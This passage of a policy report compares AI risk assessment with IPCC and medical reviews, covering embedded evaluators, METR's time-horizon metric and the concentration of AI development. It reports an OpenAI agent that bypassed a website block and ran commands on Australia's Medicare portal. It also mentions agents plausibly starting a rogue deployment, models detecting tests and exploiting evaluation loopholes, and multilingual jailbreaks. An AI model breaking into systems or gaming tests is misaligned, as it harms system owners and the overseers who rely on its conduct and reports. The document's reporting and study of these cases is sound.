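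METR had proposed a broader kind of investigation in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, which could take weeks or months. Six days with the logs was not enough to do this. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced its judgement as it negotiated the text. It stands by its findings, but a regulator with a right of entry would not have had to consider this.

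### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic began with METR, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". Six people have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

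OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot from early December. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

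| Evaluator | What it may examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic, which must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Apollo, although OpenAI can withhold supporting evidence |
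| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Transluce, subject to redactions and with nothing on internal-only models |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

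The rules about conversations with OpenAI staff could matter a good deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks the programme breaks Altman's pledge but is glad it exists, which seems a fair view of a voluntary scheme with competent assessors.

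Employees also need to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

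Critics also ask how independent the evaluators can be when the companies choose them. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic, however, pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, which would not meet the letter's standard because the two companies already run a joint business group.

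### Why developers hold back

Developers worry about theft, among other things. Each outsider with access is one more person thieves could target, and evaluators have weaker defences than the largest companies. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key to some publicly available models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

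Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, as they do at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this suits an organisation that can send six people to San Francisco for months. Another option is what *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. A remote version could in principle serve a university in Nairobi just as well, if the developer trusted the software that prevented copying.

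Developers also worry that a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals. This is a good reason to delay or edit a publication, but a poor reason to keep a vetted evaluator from seeing the evidence. Software security researchers have long handled the problem by telling the company before they publish.

Companies' terms of use often forbid the tests that safety research requires, and a company can close the account of an uninvited researcher who runs them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their products in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. The promise would be a small burden on developers and would help researchers who have no contract, wherever they live, but it would not give anyone access to a model's internals.

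Trade secrets are the hardest objection to answer, because the information competitors most want is sometimes also the best evidence about risk. Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR has responded by walling off its evaluation team, so that even colleagues working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

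Precautions like these make it safer to show evidence to an evaluator, but they don't help anyone else check the evaluator's conclusions. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October, under an arrangement that predates the September pledge. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

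Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. The argument is plausible, but a company that was only protecting its lead would also make it. METR has not always found the cuts so severe. METR (2025) reviewed the full draft of an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance.

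Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is a partial remedy because a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Companies could give a scientific panel's reviewers the same access, under the same duty of confidentiality. Without such an arrangement, the UN AI Panel could cite METR's estimate, but its reviewers, unlike the IPCC's, could not ask to see the unpublished evidence behind it.

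## Does AI move too fast for the methods of climate and health assessment?

Even if every developer opened its records to a scientific panel, the panel would need months to read them, argue and write, and companies might have replaced the models by the time it published. But this doesn't show that AI moves too fast for climate-style assessment, because assessments don't have to be slow and not everything worth assessing about AI changes quickly.

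### How long an assessment takes

The IPCC finished its first assessment in 21 months, and each of the next five took longer than the one before. The dates below come from a *Q&A* on the IPCC timetable by Carbon Brief, a specialist climate publication.

| Cycle | Began | Final synthesis report | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | December 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
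| Third | September 1997 | September 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | November 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | November 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | March 2023 | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | Late 2029 (planned) | About 6 years 5 months |

The basic method, in which appointed experts review the literature and governments approve a summary, therefore doesn't have to take six years. Authors now have far more research to read, and the IPCC writes extra reports between the main ones. IPCC documents attribute the length of the sixth cycle to the pandemic and to an unprecedented number of reports.

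Since January 2024, governments have also argued about when to publish the three working group reports of the seventh cycle. Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries want all three in 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress that ends that November. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

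In October 2026, delegates in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth session in a row to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment report (AR7). *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four remaining options. All of them put the physical science report in April or May 2028, while the date for the mitigation report varies from September 2028 to July 2029. Governments have therefore spent nearly three years disputing a difference of at most ten months. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing everything in 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

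Some of the countries asking for more time would also benefit from weaker climate policy. Kari De Pryck of the University of Geneva told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction, but that the concerns about inclusion are legitimate. Patricia Nying'uro, Kenya's official contact for the IPCC, argues that researchers in developing countries need time to complete and publish studies before the cut-off date. Authors from poorer countries may also struggle to take leave from their jobs for unpaid IPCC work, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

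The same argument applies more strongly to a yearly AI report. A short deadline favours people who already have results, and most of them work in rich countries. But many of the poorest and most exposed countries want the IPCC to hurry, so the disagreement over speed isn't simply between rich and poor countries.

Assessors also have to wait for research to be published. Björk and Solomon (2013), in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, found that papers took an average of nine months to go from submission to publication in chemistry and 18 months in business and economics. Ross and colleagues (2012) found that fewer than half of 635 trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health had results in a journal within 30 months of finishing.

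AI researchers rely more on conferences than climate and medical researchers do. NeurIPS, the conference that Bommasani wanted to run assessment pilots, usually takes submissions in May, decides on them in September and meets in December. Many authors post their papers online as soon as they finish them. Assessors can therefore read AI results much sooner than climate or medical ones, though often before any reviewer has checked them.

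### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how fast AI improves is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt each one several times. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time and finds where success falls to 50 per cent.

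In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has one of an hour. That is a 17-fold rise in 23 months, or one doubling every five or six months. An hour's horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for an hour. It might finish an "hour-long" task in five minutes, or fail at it.

The UN AI Panel cites one study that found the length of certain software tasks doubling every four to seven months, a description that fits METR's work. Growth over any period is 2 raised to the number of doublings in it:

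| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in six years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 doublings, 8 times | 18 doublings, about 260,000 times |
| 7 months | 1.7 doublings, 3.3 times | 10.3 doublings, about 1,250 times |

Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. These figures are rough, but the increase is at least threefold in a year, in line with the slower rate.

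The six-year figures assume steady doubling and are not forecasts. Starting from one hour, the slower rate leads to tasks that would take a person about seven months of full-time work, and the faster rate to tasks that would take 130 years. A three-month difference in doubling time makes the two results differ by a factor of about 200. Nobody could test the larger one, since no person has ever done a 130-year task for comparison. Steady doubling also depends on developers continuing to increase their spending and computing power, which they can't do indefinitely, while AI that speeds up AI research could make growth faster. Scientists starting an IPCC-length assessment would therefore not know what kind of AI their final report would describe.

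METR's measure has shorter-term problems too. It covers software tasks with clear ways of checking success, and most work is messier. It is also based on even odds of success, and an employer might want far better. METR has few very long tasks and says it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current set. Its estimates also change with the period and method used. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 196 days for the full period since 2019 but 89 days since 2024, which is faster than the UN AI Panel's whole range. Two months later, a change to its method cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A longer horizon also doesn't directly measure danger, because some harms depend on things other than software skill, such as access to a laboratory.

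### What two reports missed

The *International AI Safety Report* appeared in February 2026 and used evidence from before December 2025. The UN AI Panel's preliminary report followed on 1 July. Both were quick by the standards of the IPCC, whose last physical science report had an evidence cut-off six months before publication, but they still missed a good deal.

| Report | What came too late for it |
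|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | METR's faster doubling estimate (January); METR's finding that agents inside four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment (May); the attack on Hugging Face (July) |
| UN AI Panel, 1 July 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face, less than two weeks later; METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report; the promises of embedded evaluators (September); METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (autumn) |

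Even simple numbers went out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and five months later the UN AI Panel counted over a billion users of conversational AI.

The general findings held up better. Bengio's team had already warned that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The UN AI Panel had written that nothing guarantees agents will obey instructions and that cases of disobedience were accumulating. The Hugging Face attack was much more serious than the examples either group had, but it didn't contradict their findings. A government that acted on the broad warnings in July would have had little reason to reverse its decisions in August.

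Papers that miss the cut-off for one climate assessment can go into a later one, as IPCC chair Jim Skea said in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*. This works in climate science because a measurement of sea level will still be useful in six years. A test of an AI model may not be, because the model might no longer be in use by then.

### The evidence dilemma

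Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting for better evidence. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN AI Panel uses the same idea but stresses the danger of waiting, because by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what it will do. By the time its effects are obvious, people depend on it and it is hard to change.

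Governments have acted under this kind of uncertainty before. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC judged that scientists would probably need a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations. Governments still agreed a climate convention two years later, and the report played a decisive role in creating it, according to *A Model at its Limits* (Bremer and Wagner, 2025). The convention set up regular meetings and reporting but no binding limits on emissions, so acting early committed governments to fairly little.

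The evidence required for a measure should depend on how much harm it would do if it turned out to be a mistake. A duty to report serious AI incidents is cheap and easy to repeal, and it produces evidence. A ban on training models above a certain size could do real damage if the fears behind it proved unfounded, so it needs a stronger case. Companies and governments can also agree in advance that if a test finds a certain dangerous ability, the developer must add certain safeguards. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks, most of them voluntary. These commitments save time once the evidence arrives, provided the tests are good enough to detect the dangerous abilities.

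### Living reviews in health

Medical assessments go out of date too. A systematic review looks for every study on a question, judges the quality of each and, where they are similar enough, combines their results. Borah and colleagues (2017) found that such reviews took 67 weeks on average from registration to publication. Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, followed 100 reviews and found that 7 per cent already needed updating when they were published. Half, however, went at least five and a half years before needing an update, so a slow review is adequate for many medical questions.

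Health researchers developed the living systematic review, which they keep updating as new studies appear. The team sets out its question and methods in a published protocol, then searches databases and trial registers at short intervals, often monthly, using software to help discard irrelevant papers. When a relevant trial turns up, reviewers extract the results, judge how likely they are to be biased and recalculate the overall result. They publish a new version if the answer has changed enough to matter, and otherwise record the date of the latest search. Cochrane recommends the approach only when the question matters to decisions, the existing evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely to change the answer.

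COVID-19 was the largest test of living reviews. Cochrane's first review of convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients, appeared in May 2020 and covered eight studies with 32 patients in total. The fourth version, in May 2021, covered 13 studies with more than 48,000 participants and found high-certainty evidence that plasma did not reduce deaths in moderate or severe disease.

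Guidelines also changed quickly. On 16 June 2020 a large British trial, RECOVERY, announced that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated patients by about a third. Eleven weeks later, on 2 September, the World Health Organization recommended steroids for severe cases in the first version of a living guideline. In November it advised against the antiviral remdesivir for patients in hospital. In 2022, after new trials, it suggested the drug for some high-risk patients with milder illness.

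Keeping reviews current took a lot of skilled labour because every new version repeated part of the original work, and some teams that announced living reviews never published an update. Haste also let bad research into reviews. Several early reviews of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, included an Egyptian trial that reported a large fall in deaths but was available only as an unreviewed paper online. In July 2021 the server hosting the paper withdrew it after Jack Lawrence, a student in London, found copied text and implausible patient data. When Andrew Hill and his colleagues removed this and other doubtful trials from their review, the apparent benefit disappeared. AI assessors run the same risk because they depend heavily on unreviewed papers.

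Reviewers of AI studies would find it harder to combine results than medical reviewers do. Dexamethasone was the same drug in every hospital, so each trial added to what reviewers knew about it. Two studies of "AI" a year apart may concern very different models, and averaging them could produce a number that describes neither. AI evaluations also lack a register like the ones that let medical reviewers find trials before the results are published.

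Some questions stay relevant as models change, such as whether AI helps novices carry out dangerous laboratory work, or how long a given kind of safeguard withstands determined attackers. A living review could track the answers by recording the model and date of each test and looking for a trend.

### Updates between annual reports

The AI panels have so far used lighter methods. Bengio's team issued two short "key updates" in October and November 2025, between its first and second reports. The UN AI Panel has promised thematic briefs on fast-moving issues and will next report in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027.

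The UN panel released its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack it examines. That was slightly faster than the World Health Organization's response to the dexamethasone result. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. It separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and does not predict a severe loss of control.

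The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations article notes. The lighter scrutiny matters most for the brief's gravest concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The outside investigators at OpenAI had not had time to trace the agents' behaviour to their training, so the brief had to rely on wider research on this point. The panel therefore has good reason to return to the subject in its next full report.

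| Product | Typical timing | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | Every five to seven years | Several rounds of expert and government review, then line-by-line approval of the summary |
| IPCC special report | Nearly three years from request to publication for the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming | Much the same |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yearly | Outside specialists, then advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, with industry and civil society |
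| UN AI Panel's annual report | Yearly | The panel's own members; the UN does not approve the findings |
| UN AI Panel's first thematic brief | Ten weeks after the event | Lighter than for the annual report |
| Living review in health | Searches often monthly | A fixed protocol, with a new version when the answer changes |

### What changes slowly

Governments want to know how AI will affect jobs, schools and hospitals, as well as what the latest model can do. Those effects depend on people changing how they work. The UN AI Panel points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while electricity took decades to reach most households. But it distinguishes access to AI from adoption, which requires organisations to find uses for it, train staff, improve their data and redesign their procedures. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic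 retinopathy, a cause of blindness. The screening prevented blindness because an existing care network made sure patients got treatment, and a better model would still need that network.

Adoption also varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

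Evidence on jobs comes even more slowly and is harder to interpret. The UN AI Panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers and the Danish one does not, so part of the difference may come from the choice of workers studied. More years of data from more countries would help to settle the question.

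Institutions and expertise also change slowly. By the UN's count, 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance, and a specialist who starts training today will need years to qualify. These processes could speed up if agents become good enough to do whole jobs without much reorganisation around them, so assessors should check every year whether they are still slow.

A slow assessment can also win agreement that a fast one can't. Bremer and Wagner interviewed nine IPCC contributors, mostly senior scientists based in Europe, and suggest that the consensus the IPCC reaches with governments on each report may matter more than the report itself. This agreement is worth waiting for on questions whose answers won't be out of date by the time it is reached.

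| Question | How quickly the answer dates | Suitable assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What can the newest model do? | Weeks or months | Direct tests of each model |
| What does a serious incident imply? | Months | A brief, with a fuller review later |
| Which kinds of safeguard hold up against attack? | About a year | A yearly report or a living review |
| How is AI changing jobs, schools and clinics? | Several years | A full review, with time for new studies in poorer countries |
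| Which laws and institutions reduce harm? | Several years | A full review that compares countries |

Countries without frontier developers can contribute most to the last two. The UN AI Panel finds that economic studies of AI are skewed towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. A researcher in Nairobi can find out whether a chatbot has improved care at local clinics without access to a developer's weights, but she needs funding and a year or two for the study.

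## What changes when only a few countries host the developers?

Almost all the leading AI developers are based in the United States or China. A researcher in Nairobi can study local clinics without a developer's help, but neither she nor a researcher in Berlin or Tokyo can examine a new closed model without it. Climate and health institutions designed their remedies for a gap between rich and poor countries, but in AI many rich countries also depend on developers based elsewhere.

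### How concentrated development is

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports 59 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. The United States and China account for 88 per cent of the total.

The panel takes these numbers from Stanford's AI Index, but they add up to 107, while Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models for the year. The Next Web (2026) reports lower figures from the Index, with 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* gives 50 and 31, followed by five for South Korea and one each for Canada, France and Britain. The panel may have counted a model twice when institutions in two countries built it together, or used a later version of the list. The difference hardly matters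 here, because the United States and China account for about 85 per cent of the models even on the lower figures. However, "notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so a country with a few notable models may still have no frontier developer.

The panel's figures for computing power are less certain. It reports that the United States hosts 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known clusters, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent. A cluster is a large group of AI chips connected to work together. The data come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which estimates that they cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total as of March 2025.

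Nobody can check whether the clusters missing from the dataset are spread across countries in the same way as those it includes. If the dataset covers 15 per cent of the total and the American share of the rest is 60 per cent instead of 75, the true American share would be about 62 per cent. Chinese clusters are especially hard to check because *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists them without names and with rounded specifications. The Indian Express reported the 75 per cent as a share of "global AI computing capacity", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

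The figures also count machines by location, and a university in Brazil that rents time on a cluster in Texas depends on the cluster's owner and on American policy. The UN AI Panel cites the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support" as a reason to build capacity elsewhere.

### Rich countries on the outside

Epoch AI finds that Germany, Japan and France, once among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, now have marginal roles in AI clusters. The UN panel concludes that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Some of these countries have plenty of AI specialists. Stanford HAI reports that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. It also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, but those who stay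 at home still can't examine the inner workings of a closed American model.

| | Hosts frontier developers | Hosts few or none |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | United States | Germany, Japan, Australia |
| Poor and middle-income countries | China | India, Kenya |

Some countries are hard to place. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, for example, but its parent company is American.

Climate capacity building usually assumes that a rich country has something to pass on. A German institute that trains climate scientists from Kenya can let them work with a German climate model. It can also teach Kenyan researchers to test AI models, pay their salaries and buy them computing time, but it can't give them a closed frontier model to study because it doesn't have one. Germany and Kenya both need help getting access to such a model.

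Sorting countries into North and South can also mislead when governments choose experts. China counts as a developing country in UN climate negotiations. If an AI panel used the same categories, a Chinese expert and an American one would appear to balance each other, although both would come from countries that host developers. A panel that wanted to represent the other countries would need to count their experts separately.

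The older divide between rich and poor countries still matters. The UN panel considers poorer countries especially vulnerable to AI misuse because they have fewer resources to prevent harm and recover from it. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Kenya therefore needs money and training as well as access to models, while Germany mostly needs access.

### What outsiders know

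Every country has something that climate scientists or medical researchers need. It produces emissions, keeps weather records and suffers the effects of warming, and its patients and pathogens provide evidence on disease. A country outside the centre of AI development has users, languages and organisations that use AI.

| Field | What a country outside the centre holds | What experts elsewhere can get without its help |
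|---|---|---|
| Climate | Its emissions, weather records and exposure to damage | Satellite measurements and global estimates, with less local detail |
| Health | Its patients and samples of its pathogens | Little, until a disease spreads abroad |
| AI | Its users, languages and experience of AI in use | The conversations themselves, if the model runs on the developer's servers |

AI differs from climate science and global health because the developer may already have much of the data. When a nurse in Uganda asks a chatbot about a patient, her question goes to the company's computers, and her health ministry may never learn that she asked. But the company doesn't know what happened to the patient, so finding out whether the advice helped requires local records and someone who can interpret them.

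Developers can publish anonymised summaries of how people use their models, but according to the UN AI Panel there is no common standard for doing so. When people run open-weight models on their own machines, the developer cannot see how they use them, so local researchers may be the only ones able to find out.

Local knowledge also matters in designing tests. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A tester in California who asks a model for a fake bank email in English could miss it. The discussion of partnership and benefit-sharing rules covers how far outsiders can use this knowledge to bargain with companies.

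### Testing safeguards in other languages

Developers have written and tested most of their safeguards in English, which often work less well in other languages. The Zulu translations that got past GPT-4's refusals were one example. For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to give a harmful answer in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese, as in those with a lot.

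Better-resourced languages also have this problem. In *All Languages Matter* (2024), which the UN panel cites, Wang, Tu and colleagues tested four models on 14 types of safety problem in ten widely spoken languages. All four models produced more unsafe answers in the other languages than in English. The team then cut ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers to non-English questions by more than 40 per cent by changing its instructions. Developers can therefore close some of the gap with little effort once somebody has measured it.

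Companies have long since replaced the models tested in both studies. When the panel wrote in July 2026 that models produce unsafe output more readily in low-resourced languages, it relied on research about as old as these studies. The general finding is plausible for current models, but the figures may be badly out of date.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes one of the more ambitious attempts to test models across countries. Singapore's AI safety institute led the exercise with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. The teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about matters such as privacy, crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. An AI model graded the answers and people reviewed them.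 The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI grader was more reliable in some languages than in others. A company could therefore translate its tests into Telugu, use an AI grader and report a good result without noticing that the grader had misjudged the answers.

The second exercise was a red-teaming challenge, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 350 people from nine Asian countries. The recruits tested four models for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages, and got them to produce stereotypes about gender, ethnicity and nationality. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will see it. The recruits' main contribution was to recognise insults that testers from elsewhere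 would have taken for harmless answers.

Most of these countries host no frontier developer, but they ran the joint test without needing a developer's permission because the weights were public. Local testers can do much the same with a closed model that the public can use, but not with one that its developer has released only to chosen customers.

### Restricted models

Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, and the UN AI Panel notes that no outside body verifies those thresholds. One such model is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to selected organisations, mostly American companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems before criminals had similar tools. Mozilla used it to strengthen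 its Firefox browser, and Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test it.

Some of the benefit reaches everyone, since a fix to Firefox protects users in Kenya as well as in California. But software that a single government uses benefits only if that government has access to the model or a company chooses to examine the software for it.

Official Australian advice, quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, tells government agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should concentrate on basic security measures that many have neglected. There is a good case for this advice. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke says the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce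 mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. An agency that takes months to install updates will be vulnerable even if it has the best model.

But the advice covers only access for defending computers, not access for testing a model's dangers. A government may be able to defend its computers without using a restricted model, but if it can't test the model, it has to rely on the developer or an institute in another country to judge the dangers. Because wider access raises the risk of theft, it would be reasonable to start by giving access to an institute that already handles secret material.

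### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had set the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. When the website blocked the agent's access to certain information, it bypassed the restriction.

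OpenAI later told the Australian government by email that the agent had used the public reporting interface to run instructions on the server without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed the files on the server, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

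The dates come mainly from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released in November after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events.

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, and government systems do not notice |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
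| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the flaw |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI safety institute learn of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

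News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI had a record of the incident by day 54 at the latest, but took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. The news then took nine days to move through the Australian government. The initial 54-day delay is partly excusable because the company had an enormous number of runs to search. The 29-day delay is harder to defend. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email arrived, when the government still had no formal notice.

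The Australian side also did badly. It held the other half of the evidence, the portal's own records, but did not discover the break-in from them. Its AI safety institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles described the agent's contact with three other government-run sites as "entirely normal". But according to the later timeline, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

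### What Australia could do

Australia could complain, investigate its own systems and change its laws. Albanese told OpenAI of his "extreme concern" and criticised the delay. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, helped with a forensic investigation, and the minister responsible asked officials to move the portal's data to a better-protected site.

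OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation does not establish that the agent broke no law, and no court has considered whether existing law covers an agent whose developer did not intend the break-in. Burke wants to stop companies from arguing that they did not know what their systems would do.

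On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't check how well the reviewers understood the cause. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one recommendation, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review sets no reporting rule or start date, although some headlines treated the recommendation as a new obligation.

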